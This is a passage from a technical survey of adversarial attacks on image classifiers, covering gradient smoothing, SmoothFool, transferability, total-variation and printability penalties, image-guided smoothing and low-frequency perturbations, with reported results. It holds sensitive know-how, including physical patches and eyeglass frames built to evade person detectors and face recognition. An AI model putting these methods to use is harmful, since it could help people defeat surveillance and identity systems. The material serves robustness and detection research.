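After smoothing the gradient, many attacks take its sign, as the fast gradient sign method does. The sign has only two values, so wherever the smoothed gradient crosses zero, the perturbation jumps from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$ between one pixel and the next. A slow wave with a period of 32 pixels becomes a square wave, which has 81% of its energy at the original frequency and the rest in waves with periods of about 11 pixels, 6 pixels and less. Subtracting a copy blurred with a sigma of 2 leaves a residual with about 0.5% of the slow wave's energy, but about 11% of the square wave's.

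Real gradients are more like noise than like a single wave. If we blur white noise with a sigma of 2, neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.94. Taking the sign lowers the correlation to 0.78, and about one neighbouring pair in nine has opposite signs, compared with one in two without the blur. The perturbation is therefore much more coherent than one from an ordinary attack, but it is not smooth by the definitions used here, because it consists of flat blotches with hard edges. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) notes that the method of Dong and colleagues often leaves visible textures, which stand out most in the flat parts of a picture.

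Blurring the perturbation after taking its sign, rather than before, avoids sharp edges. The blurred pattern also stays within the L-infinity budget, because an average of values between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ can't leave that range. However, it uses much less of the budget, and scaling it back up may push some pixels over the limit.

Clipping can make a smooth perturbation less smooth even when no sign function is involved. Suppose the photograph has fine stripes with brightness 0.95 and 0.50, and a constant perturbation adds 0.10 to both. The bright stripes can only rise to 1, so after clipping the perturbation alternates between 0.05 and 0.10. It then contains a faint copy of the stripes at the same spatial frequency. Dabouei and colleagues found this damage at edges and in finely detailed areas, and replaced ordinary clipping with a gradual procedure. It marks the pixels that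 are out of range, blurs the marks, and lowers or raises the whole neighbourhood a little at a time until every pixel is in range. The perturbation stays smooth but becomes weaker around every bright or dark spot.

### Smoothed gradients as Sobolev gradients

Blurring the gradient can look like tampering with the best direction, since the gradient is supposed to point in the direction of steepest ascent. But "steepest" means the largest rise for a step of a given length, and it depends on how we measure length. The ordinary gradient is the answer for the L2 norm. Suppose we measure a step by

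$$\|\delta\|_g^2 = \sum_{k,l} \frac{A(k,l)^2}{g(k,l)}$$

where $A(k,l)$ is again the strength of each wave in $\delta$. Rough patterns are now expensive. For a sigma of 2, energy in a wave with a 4-pixel period costs about 139 times as much as energy in a constant, while energy in a 32-pixel wave costs only 8% more. The steepest direction under this norm is the ordinary gradient with each wave multiplied by $g$, which is exactly the blurred gradient.

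Norms that charge for a function's slopes as well as its values are called Sobolev norms, after the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, and the matching directions are Sobolev gradients. Jia and Liao give this interpretation of their own smoothed attack. The simplest Sobolev norm adds a multiple of the squared slope to the squared value:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \ell^2\|\nabla\delta\|_2^2 \qquad\text{which gives the filter}\qquad \frac{1}{1+4\pi^2\ell^2 f^2}$$

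The Sobolev filter weakens fast waves less than a Gaussian does. If we choose $\ell$ so that the two filters match on very slow waves, then at $\sigma = 2$ the Sobolev filter leaves 17% of a wave with a 4-pixel period, while the Gaussian leaves 0.7%. The Gaussian's penalty, $e^{2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$, expands into a series with every power of $f^2$, so it penalizes curvature and all higher derivatives as well as slopes.

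Blurring the gradient can be interpreted as measuring steps differently, which changes the attack's route but not the loss it maximises. Because $g$ is never zero, a wave with a 4-pixel period still grows, at 0.7% of its normal speed. After 1,000 plain gradient steps, it has grown about as much as it would in seven steps without blurring, if the gradient stays constant. Part of the smoothness therefore comes from stopping early, and a very long run could slowly restore the fine detail. A roughness penalty avoids this because it changes the quantity that the attack maximises. The interpretation also fails once the attack takes the sign of the blurred gradient, since the sign step is the steepest direction for the L-infinity norm and brings rough patterns back without penalty.

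### The geometry of SmoothFool

SmoothFool, the 2019 attack by Dabouei and colleagues, does not use the sign. It builds on DeepFool, an earlier attack that searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool treats the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes, as locally flat. It then moves towards the boundary along the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, because that is the shortest path.

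SmoothFool first runs DeepFool to find a point $x_p$ just across the boundary. It calculates the normal $w$ there, as the difference between the gradients of the two competing class scores, and blurs it to get $\tilde w = g * w$. Then it travels along the blurred direction until it reaches the flat approximation of the boundary:

$$r = \frac{w\cdot(x_p - x)}{w\cdot\tilde w}\;\tilde w$$

The real decision boundary is curved, so this step may not reach it. SmoothFool then applies its gradual clipping and repeats the procedure from the new point until the label changes.

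If $\theta$ is the angle between the normal $w$ and its blurred version $\tilde w$, a perturbation along $\tilde w$ must be $1/\cos\theta$ times as long as one along $w$ to reach a linear decision boundary. Suppose 1% of the normal's energy lies in slow waves that the blur keeps and 99% in fast waves that it removes. The angle is then 84 degrees, and the perturbation must be ten times as long. With 25% of the energy in slow waves, it must be twice as long. For a normal that resembles white noise, the factor is about $\sigma\sqrt{\pi}$, or 3.5 for a sigma of 2.

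The measured growth on ImageNet was smaller than the estimated factor of 3.5. Across five networks, the average L2 norm rose from 0.28 for DeepFool to 0.52 for SmoothFool with a sigma of 2, a factor of about 1.8. On CIFAR-10, the listed norms rise about eightfold, from 0.20 to 1.60, but that figure may be too high. Dividing the average raw roughness by the average share of roughness gives another rough estimate of squared size. This estimate roughly agrees with the listed norms for ImageNet, but for CIFAR-10 it implies growth of only about 2.5 times. The factor of 3.5 is only a guide, since it assumes a flat boundary and a white-noise normal, and SmoothFool recalculates its direction as it goes.

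The same measurements help answer the earlier question of whether ordinary perturbations are rougher than white noise. Dabouei and colleagues measured roughness using a blur with a sigma of 1, which would leave about 76% of white noise's energy in the residual. For DeepFool's perturbations, the share was 89% and 96% on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and between 66% and 87% on the five ImageNet networks. They were clearly rougher than white noise on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet this depended on the network. For SmoothFool's perturbations on ImageNet, the share was 4% to 5%.

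Dabouei and colleagues also built an attack that penalises roughness, for comparison. It fooled the ImageNet networks on 58% to 66% of images, compared with more than 99.9% for SmoothFool, and its perturbations still had about 29% to 39% of their energy in the residual. They chose the penalty weight that gave the smoothest results, so a weaker penalty might have fooled more images.

To find how smooth a perturbation can get before it stops working, Dabouei and colleagues raised sigma and recorded the largest value that still gave a certain fooling rate on the more resistant of their networks.

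| Images | Fooling rate 100% | Fooling rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide) | σ = 4.1 | σ = 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide) | σ = 8.4 | σ = 124.4 |
| ImageNet (typically 224 pixels wide) | σ = 19.3 | σ = 165.3 |

Gaussian smoothing with a sigma of 19.3 removes more than 90% of the amplitude of a wave with four cycles across a 224-pixel photograph. The perturbations that fooled the networks on every ImageNet photograph were therefore little more than broad shading. On CIFAR-10, the fooling rate was still 50% at a sigma of 32.8, about the width of the image. A blur that wide effectively reduces a perturbation to one constant per colour channel, so a carefully chosen colour cast was enough for half the images.

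SmoothFool searches for a small perturbation but sets no fixed limit on its size beyond the valid brightness range, and the perturbations did grow with sigma. Comparing the 100% figure with the success rate of a PGD attack limited to 4/255 would therefore be misleading.

The effect also varied between classes. At a sigma of 100, SmoothFool changed the label of 52% of bird pictures on one CIFAR-10 network but only 6.5% of cars. On the other network, it changed the label most often for dogs (53%) and again least often for cars (2%). One plausible reason is that overall colour helps identify some classes more than others, though the pictures alone don't explain the variation, because the results differed between the networks. In separate tests against defences, smoother perturbations generally got past the defences more often.

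### Why smooth perturbations often transfer better

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model's gradients attacks a different model, the source, and hopes that the perturbation also works on the target. Much of the fine detail in a gradient comes from a network's own pooling and skipped pixels, so another network is unlikely to share it. Coarse patterns are more likely to reflect the objects in the photograph, which both networks have to recognise.

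In a simple linear example, a source model and a target model have loss gradients of length 1. Each gradient has 10% of its energy in a slow pattern that both share and 90% in a fast pattern unrelated to the other's. A perturbation of length 1 along the source gradient raises the source model's loss by 1 and the target model's by only 0.1. Blurring away the fast part and scaling the perturbation back to length 1 makes both losses rise by 0.32, which is about a third of the original effect on the source and three times the original effect on the target.

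Dong and colleagues found this pattern in a milder form. Their one-step comparison is unusually well controlled, because the sign step changes nearly every value by 16/255 with or without the blur, so the perturbations have almost the same size under either norm. Blurring the gradient raised the success rate against eight defended ImageNet models by 6 to 22 percentage points. A narrower blur raised success against ordinary models by 1 to 15 points, but lowered it on the source model by 1 to 5 points. In a stronger attack that also resizes the image at random, the blur slightly lowered some transfer rates between ordinary models. When that attack combined four source models, the blur raised its average success against the defended models from 62% to 82%.

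The gains from smoothing nearly vanished in the one-step attack under an L2 budget. In 31 of 32 comparisons, the change was between −0.3 and +4.2 points. The L2 budget was smaller overall, equivalent to a typical change of 10/255. But size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the unblurred attack did about as well on many of the models as it did under the L-infinity budget. Some of the benefit of smoothing there may arise because the sign step makes blotches that have full strength everywhere.

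SmoothFool's transfer results are modest too. Perturbations made for VGG16 fooled ResNet-101 12.6% of the time without smoothing and 20.7% with a sigma of 10. The rate in the opposite direction rose from 15.2% to 19.9%. Dabouei and colleagues scaled every perturbation to the same maximum change, 16/255. This probably favours smooth perturbations, because they stay near the maximum over wide areas and so have more energy than spiky ones, which reach it at only a few pixels. Universal perturbations, which are single patterns that work on many images, transferred best at a sigma of 5 for three of the five networks and less well at 10.

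More recent work supports using coarse perturbations but does not show that more blur is always better. Shaar and colleagues search for a perturbation in the compressed code of an image generator, whose decoder turns small changes to the code into mostly low-frequency changes to the image. With the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the source, their attack fooled four transformer-based models 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best competing attack. Their perturbations had relatively less energy at middle and high frequencies than the alternatives. The limit on perturbation size was soft, so some of the advantage may come from larger perturbations.

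Yet applying a Gaussian blur to the code change every ten steps lowered the average success of the attack's basic version from 96.8% to 82.0%. The blur also made the perturbation about 30% smaller, judging by the change in signal-to-noise ratio, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness either. Still, it shows that smoothing can hurt an attack more than it helps, especially when the perturbation is already coarse.

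In this literature, "Gaussian smoothing" can also mean averaging the gradient over copies of an image, each with different random noise. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten copies to attack models that rate image quality. The averaging smooths the loss as a function of the image but doesn't link neighbouring pixels, so the perturbation can remain just as grainy. It still helped the attack transfer. On one target model, it lowered the rank correlation between quality scores before and after the attack from 0.84 to 0.67, where a lower value means a more damaging attack. Too much noise weakened the attack again. Part of the effect of blurring the gradient may therefore come from removing the source model's quirks, which an attacker can also do without making the perturbation smooth.

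*Season* (2026) keeps the high frequencies, on the view that earlier methods suppress much that is useful. It separates the fine part of the gradient from the rest and uses that part to attack background textures. This is consistent with the linear model above, in which a blur improves transfer only if the two networks don't share the fine patterns it removes.

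## Total variation, image-guided smoothing and other naturalness constraints

Gaussian smoothing softens every edge in the perturbation, regardless of what the photograph shows there. Total variation allows sharp edges if there are few of them, and image-guided smoothing allows them mainly where the photograph has edges of its own. A constraint learned from data can allow any detail that real objects have. The choice of constraint affects what evidence is left for a detector.

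### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring values. For a perturbation or printed pattern $r$, the usual formula is

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

For a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. If the values rise from 0 to 1 across nine pixels, the total variation is 1 whether they rise in one jump or in eight equal steps of 1/8. If we square the differences before adding them, the sum is still 1 for the jump but only 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8 for the eight steps.

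| Nine values in a row | Total variation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| One jump from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight equal steps from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Up, down and up again, in jumps of 1 | 3 | 3 |

A row that only rises has a total variation equal to its overall rise, however suddenly it climbs. Only reversals increase the total further. The squared penalty here is eight times larger for a sudden jump than for the ramp, and the ratio grows with the length of the ramp. For signals on a continuous domain, the ratio becomes infinite. Bredies and Holler (2019), in *Higher-order total variation approaches and generalisations*, show that a function with a jump lies outside the classical Sobolev spaces, which require slopes of finite size. Its total variation is the height of the jump.

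A flat region with a sharp border has a total variation of roughly its contrast times the length of its border. By the formula above, an 8 by 8 pixel block that stands out by 1 has a total variation of about 31. Scattering the same 64 pixels singly raises it to about 219 without changing the L2 norm. A total variation penalty therefore discourages grainy perturbations much more than sticker-like ones.

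This doesn't yet explain why the penalty tends to produce flat patches, since a ramp costs no more than a step. The reason is the small reversals. For a linear model with gradient $w$, an attack with this penalty maximises

$$w\cdot\delta - \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 - \lambda\,TV(\delta)$$

Completing the square turns this into minimising $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\delta - w/\mu\|_2^2 + \lambda\,TV(\delta)$, a standard method for removing noise from images, applied here to the gradient. Take $\mu = 1$, $\lambda = 1/4$ and the gradient (0, 2, 1, 3), a slope with one small reversal. The solution is (0.25, 1.5, 1.5, 2.75), where the reversal has become a plateau with a jump on each side. Lowering the 2 and raising the 1 reduces the total variation until they meet. After that the values never fall, so the total variation is the last value minus the first, and only moving the ends closer together reduces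 it. A blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ (repeating the end values) gives a gradual slope instead, (0.5, 1.25, 1.75, 2.5).

A real gradient has reversals nearly everywhere, so the penalty often turns it into a staircase of plateaus. *A higher order model for image restoration* (2007) proves that such staircases occur even in one dimension. Bredies and Holler explain that this is a defect in photo restoration because it creates false edges. The penalty leaves the same false edges in an adversarial perturbation. The plateaus have little grain inside, but their borders still contain high frequencies.

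### Printing and the printability penalty

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues brought total variation into adversarial attacks in 2016 with *Accessorize to a Crime*, a study of face recognition. When their attack could alter a whole face digitally, it changed each pixel by only 1.7 brightness levels on average. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would have destroyed such a subtle change. So they confined the attack to the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the image, where the pattern could be strong without seeming out of place. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) notes that physical attacks generally need strong patterns because a sensor has to pick them up.

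Sharif and colleagues gave two reasons for penalising total variation. Photographs are mostly patches where colour changes gradually, so a smooth pattern is less likely to look suspicious. Cameras are also unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. Printers lose fine detail too, which *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists among the main obstacles to physical attacks.

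Smoothness doesn't help if the printer can't produce the colours, so the same study added a non-printability score. For a pixel of colour $\hat p$ and a set $P$ of printable colours, the score is

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p\in P}|\hat p - p|$$

The product is zero if the pixel matches any printable colour. Otherwise, its size is hard to interpret because it depends on how many colours are in the set. The study used 30 colours, and thirty distances of 0.6 multiply to about 0.0000002. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, replaced the product with the distance to the nearest printable colour, which rises steadily as a colour moves out of the printer's range.

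The printability score depends on a pattern's colours but not their arrangement, so noise in printable colours gets a perfect score, and total variation is needed to penalise it. Together the two penalties favour flat areas in a limited palette, but they still leave a lot of freedom. In Sharif and colleagues' physical trials, three people wearing printed frames avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of images, although one of them needed larger frames against one of the networks. Attempts to pass as a particular other person succeeded in 16% to 100% of images.

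Thys and colleagues used both penalties to make a square patch that hid people from the object detector YOLOv2. When they pasted the patch digitally onto test photographs, YOLOv2 found only 26.46% of the people it had found in the clean photographs. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87.14%, so covering part of a person explains little of the effect. They also filmed a printed patch, which seemed to work quite well, but they did not measure its success rate.

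Later work kept the total variation penalty. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses the same formula for patches meant to fool visible-light and infrared cameras at once. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes a refinement that sets a smoothness threshold and delays the penalty, which helps the optimisation converge. The printability score is less common. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) left it out because its patches appeared on a screen.

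Neither penalty makes a pattern look like anything in particular. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes conventional patches as conspicuous even with both penalties. The patches are coherent and printable, but a person who sees one on a T-shirt may well wonder what it is.

### Clusters of pixels

A printed pattern also has to work at different sizes. When a person walks away from the camera, each pixel of the image covers more of the pattern and averages its colours. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels turns a uniform grey when it shrinks to half its width, while a block of eight by eight pixels becomes a block of four by four. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) builds patches from coarse pieces for this reason.

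Bagley and colleagues group pixels that are close in both position and colour into clusters called superpixels, and give every pixel the average colour of its cluster. Earlier superpixel attacks fixed the clusters before optimising, but this one regroups the pixels as the patch changes. To calculate gradients through the clustering, they assume that a tiny change in colour doesn't move any pixel to another cluster. Each pixel's gradient then becomes the average gradient of its cluster, so all the pixels in a cluster get the same update. This amounts to blurring within each cluster but not across its borders.

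Bagley and colleagues measured the effect with average precision, a standard detection score that is lower when the attack is stronger. All the patches in the table were pasted digitally onto the photographs, and the target was again YOLOv2.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 92.23 |
| The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues | 24.97 |
| A patch clustered only after training | 30.64 |
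| First superpixel patch | 22.23 |
| Second superpixel patch | 16.28 |

The better superpixel patch clearly beat the 2019 patch. Some of that lead may come from selection, because the study trained patches with many settings and reported only two. The advantage also varied by detector. On YOLOv5s, one of the newer detectors, the 2019 patch did better than both superpixel patches (33.25, against 37.73 and 44.20). In physical tests with a screen and life-sized cardboard figures, the superpixel patches did better at most distances from 2 to 9 metres, though the results were erratic.

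Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were too coarse to be effective. Above that number, adding a total variation penalty made almost no difference in the digital tests. This is plausible, since clustering had already removed the grain that the penalty is meant to reduce.

By the arithmetic above, total variation permits hard edges, although Bagley and colleagues contrast it with their hard-edged clusters and describe it as producing only smoothed gradients of colour. Total variation penalises grain, while their clustering forbids any variation inside a cluster and so leaves a trace of flat cells with sharp outlines. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related design for clothing, a camouflage of coloured polygons with a penalty on polygons that are too small.

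### Smoothing guided by the image

The constraints so far apply the same rule everywhere on a pattern. The smoothing method of Zhang and colleagues, from 2019, instead takes its rule from the photograph under attack. It treats the photograph as a graph, in which each pixel is a node and links connect neighbouring pixels. The link between pixels $i$ and $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = k_f(x_i, x_j)\,k_s(p_i, p_j)$$

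where $k_f$ falls as the colours $x_i$ and $x_j$ grow apart and $k_s$ falls with the distance between the positions $p_i$ and $p_j$. Two neighbouring pixels of sky have a strong link, while a pixel of sky and a pixel of roof have a weak one.

Given a rough perturbation $z$, the method looks for a perturbation $r$ that stays close to $z$ but differs little between strongly linked pixels. It minimises

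$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left\|\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{r_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\sum_i\|r_i - z_i\|^2$$

where $d_i$ is the total weight of pixel $i$'s links and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the smoothing. Because the expression is quadratic, setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation with an exact solution:

$$r = (1-\alpha)(I - \alpha\mathcal{W})^{-1}z = (1-\alpha)\big(z + \alpha\mathcal{W}z + \alpha^2\mathcal{W}^2z + \dots\big)$$

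The matrix $\mathcal{W}$ has entries $w_{ij}/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, and multiplying by it spreads each value one step along its links. The solution is a weighted mixture of $z$ and copies of $z$ that have spread one step, two steps and so on. At the smoothing strength used for ImageNet, $\alpha = 0.997$, the weighted average is about 332 steps. In a plain sky with links only between nearest neighbours, that carries a value about 18 pixels. A final rescaling keeps the overall strength of the perturbation about the same.

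Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the link across the edge in the middle is weak enough to ignore. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the rough perturbation (4, 0, 0, −4) becomes about (2.1, 1.9, −1.9, −2.1). The result is nearly constant on each side and jumps at the edge, where the photograph's own contrast helps hide it. A Gaussian blur would spread part of the change across the edge.

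In textured areas, a pixel has strong links only to the few neighbours that resemble it, so the perturbation can change as often as the texture does. But the method divides by the total weight of the links, so only relative similarity matters. If each pixel were linked to its four nearest neighbours, all the links on a perfect checkerboard of single pixels would be equally weak, and the smoothing would be as strong as on a plain wall. Real grass and fur are probably too irregular for this to matter much.

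Zhang and colleagues added the smoothing to two attacks. For a version of PGD with an L2 budget, they smoothed the gradient before each step. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label, they optimised a hidden variable $z$ and applied its smoothed copy to the photograph. The table gives each attack's success rate and the mean L2 norm of its perturbations, first without smoothing and then with it.

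| Network (ImageNet) | Attack | Success | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | Carlini–Wagner | 99% → 99% | 4.91 → 3.00 |
| InceptionV3 | PGD | 100% → 96% | 1.80 → 2.10 |
| ResNetV2 | Carlini–Wagner | 99% → 98% | 9.84 → 5.99 |
| ResNetV2 | PGD | 100% → 93% | 3.63 → 4.80 |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | Carlini–Wagner | 95% → 75% | 6.43 → 6.22 |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | PGD | 100% → 69% | 3.89 → 7.86 |

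The norms are averages over successful attacks only. This matters most for the adversarially trained network, where the smoothed Carlini–Wagner attack has a slightly lower mean norm but failed on a quarter of the images. Those images probably needed large perturbations, so the mean understates the perturbation size the smoothed attack requires. On a similarly trained network for handwritten digits, smoothing instead raised the attack's success rate from 93% to 99%.

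Zhang and colleagues were surprised that smoothing reduced the size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations, since an extra constraint should make the smallest successful perturbation larger or leave it the same. The first two rows of the table largely explain the reduction. On the same network, plain PGD succeeded on every image with a mean norm of 1.80, so the unsmoothed Carlini–Wagner result of 4.91 was far from the minimum, and a change in method could reduce it considerably. Even the smoothed result of 3.00 was larger than plain PGD's.

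Like blurring the gradient, the smoothing still allows every perturbation, because its matrix is invertible. A perfect optimiser would therefore find the same smallest perturbation with or without it. But on a plain area, the smoothing reduces a checkerboard of single pixels to about 0.15% of its strength. The hidden variable would have to become enormous to produce one, so a search of limited length will hardly ever get there.

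It is less certain why the plain attack did so badly. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is how Adam, the optimiser it used, handles penalties on the L2 norm. Adam divides each pixel's step by the recent size of that pixel's gradient, so pixels that hardly affect the label can move about as far as those that matter. Smoothing would average out many of these wasted changes. The smoothed attack also handled brightness limits differently, so smoothing may not account for the whole improvement.

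PGD had less waste to remove, and the smoothing made each of its steps less effective. This effect was strongest on handwritten digits, where the mean norm nearly doubled, from 1.71 to 3.36. Those images consist mostly of flat black and white areas, so the smoothed gradient had little in common with the original one. A photograph of flat stripes caused a similar problem. It left few smooth patterns available to the attack and led to one of its largest perturbations.

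Image-guided smoothing leaves a faint copy of the photograph in the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues call this copy a phantom. Subtracting the original photograph makes it visible, but they left open whether an algorithm could find statistical evidence without the original. An algorithm could examine the fine noise that remains in textured areas, although the texture makes that noise harder to measure.

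### Constraints learned from data

No smoothness formula describes what a pair of glasses looks like, so researchers can train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, and let the attack change only those numbers. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, used this approach for eyeglass frames. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, a second network learns to tell generated frames from real ones, and the generator learns to produce frames that the second network classifies as real. Sharif and colleagues reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous than earlier ones.

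Restricting an attack to a generator's outputs doesn't ensure a natural-looking image, because an extreme input vector can still produce a strange one. Nguyen and colleagues describe a patch attack that therefore limits the vector's norm, and this limit controls the balance between realism and attack success. The attack also keeps a total variation penalty. Realistic images aren't always smooth, and a realistic picture of fur, for example, is full of fine detail that a printer could lose.

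Recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys several that produce patches against object detectors. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), a patch optimised pixel by pixel had an aggressive texture that was hard to print, so the attack instead altered the compressed code of a diffusion model and penalised large changes to that code.

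Other learned constraints need no generator. In *D2B*, Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020) limit how far a perturbation may shift a network's activations relative to each unit's normal values. The limit is measured in percentiles, so the attack can shift a unit further when its value is already unusual. If a unit's values follow a bell curve, a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile is a quarter of a standard deviation, while a move from the 85th to the 95th is 0.6. The resulting changes were concentrated on the existing features of the photograph and mostly absent from plain backgrounds. Image-guided smoothing has a similar effect, although this method includes no explicit smoothness constraint. Xu and colleagues report a 95% success rate with images that people could not easily tell from clean ones, even though the attack had no fixed limit on pixel changes.

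Learned constraints therefore account for content as well as smoothness. They can rule out a smooth green cast that no camera would produce, and permit sharp whiskers on a cat. The trace they leave probably depends on the model behind them, including any texture that a generator tends to give all its images. Many of these attacks also need a substitute model to guide them, and *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) points out that the substitute may steer them in the wrong direction when the target reveals only its answers.

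*NatADiff* (2025) dispenses with a starting photograph and generates whole images that a classifier gets wrong. It matched the best existing attacks on the model it was built against and transferred much better to other models. Because these images have no original to subtract, there is no perturbation to measure for norm, roughness or total variation, and a detector would have to judge the image as a whole.

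## Whether models are vulnerable mainly at high frequencies

Detectors that look for fine noise depend on the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) repeats this belief, citing earlier work that attributes models' sensitivity to slight distortions to their reliance on high-frequency features. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call it a misconception that arose for two reasons. People assumed that a change nobody can see must be fine-grained, and early defences that blurred or compressed images had some success, mostly on the small images of CIFAR-10. Removing the low frequencies instead can't settle the question, because it also destroys the content of the picture.

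The belief that models are vulnerable mainly at high frequencies combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that standard attacks such as PGD produce high-frequency perturbations. The second is that only such perturbations can fool models. The third is that a model hardened against standard attacks is equally hard to fool at every frequency. A detector of fine noise can catch PGD if the first claim is true, but it can catch attackers who choose their own frequencies only if the second is also true. If the third were true, a hardened model could cope with whatever the detector missed.

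### What standard attacks produce

The claim about attacks is largely true for convolutional networks on small images, and less clearly true for large photographs and for transformers.

Maiya and colleagues ran PGD against ResNet-18 networks and measured how strongly the output responded to each frequency in the perturbation. They separated the frequencies with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the response was strongest at high frequencies. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, it was strongest at low to middle frequencies. The difference persisted with another architecture, with L2 attacks and with shrunken versions of the larger images, so Maiya and colleagues attribute it to the dataset and not just to image size.

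More recently, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also found that PGD perturbations for an ordinary vision transformer relied less on high frequencies on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The SmoothFool study's roughness measurements show a similar difference, with ordinary perturbations clearly rougher than white noise on CIFAR-10 but not consistently rougher on ImageNet.

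Shao and colleagues found that the power of PGD perturbations on ImageNet rises towards the highest frequencies. This result and that of Maiya and colleagues can both be correct, because Shao and colleagues added up the power in whole rings of waves, while Maiya and colleagues looked at each wave separately. If the power per wave halves between 14 and 56 cycles per image, the ring at 56 still has twice the total power, because it contains four times as many waves.

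Which frequencies a model is vulnerable at also depends on its architecture. Chen and colleagues attacked convolutional networks and vision transformers without any frequency limit, then removed the high frequencies from the attacked images. With only the low frequencies present, convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images as on clean ones. As they restored more frequencies, the networks' accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. At low to middle frequencies, transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

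Filtering also harms clean images, which makes these curves hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues therefore swapped frequency bands between clean and attacked copies, so that every image kept a full spectrum. On an ordinary ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies of the attacked copy caused most of the drop in accuracy. These results don't support their suggestion that simply filtering out these frequencies can effectively protect convolutional networks. Accuracy peaked at about 40% even though the attacks didn't account for the filter, and an attacker who knew about it could target the frequencies it lets through.

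Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, repeatedly split images into coarser and finer frequency bands and compared clean and attacked copies within each band. After one split, the copies differed most in the high band. After three, they differed most in the finer parts of coarser bands, and the band the study labels highest ranked third. Because the comparison is relative to the image's own content in each band, it shows where a perturbation stands out, which may not be where it has the most power.

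All these measurements concern attacks that adjust pixels directly. The generator-based attack of Shaar and colleagues produced mostly low-frequency perturbations, so the high frequencies in the other attacks' perturbations come partly from the attack method and won't always be there for a detector to find.

### Attacks confined to low frequencies

The claim about models is false. Attacks without any high frequencies can fool ordinary models, often nearly as reliably as unrestricted ones.

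Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) gave the early evidence in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. They described the perturbation by its DCT and let the attack change only the lowest fraction $r$ of the frequencies in each direction. With $r = 1/8$, a 224-pixel photograph has 28 × 28 adjustable waves in each colour channel. This gives the attack 2,352 adjustable numbers instead of 150,528, which is 1/64 as many, and the finest stripes it can make repeat about every 16 pixels. They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack inside this space. The norms in the table are calculated from their mean squared errors.

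| Fraction of frequencies kept in each direction | Adjustable numbers | Success rate | Typical L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

At $r = 1/8$, the attack still succeeded every time, with perturbations about 1.6 times as long. In the linear model used earlier for SmoothFool, that factor means the low-frequency space holds about 40% of the gradient's energy ($s \approx 0.4$). If the gradient resembled white noise, the space would hold only 1/64 of its energy and the perturbation would have to be eight times as long. The 40% is probably an overestimate, because the unrestricted Carlini–Wagner attack can end far from the smallest possible perturbation. But low frequencies are clearly much more useful to an attacker than their small number suggests.

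Guo and colleagues also added random noise to 1,000 photographs. Low-frequency noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than ordinary noise of the same norm, most often at about $r = 1/8$. The linear model explains this difference, because random noise in a space with $m$ dimensions typically shifts the output in proportion to $\sqrt{s/m}$. For the low-frequency space, with $s = 0.4$ and $m = 2{,}352$, this is about five times the value for the full space. An arbitrary space of the same size would contain only 1/64 of the gradient's energy, so noise in it would typically shift the output no more than noise in the full space.

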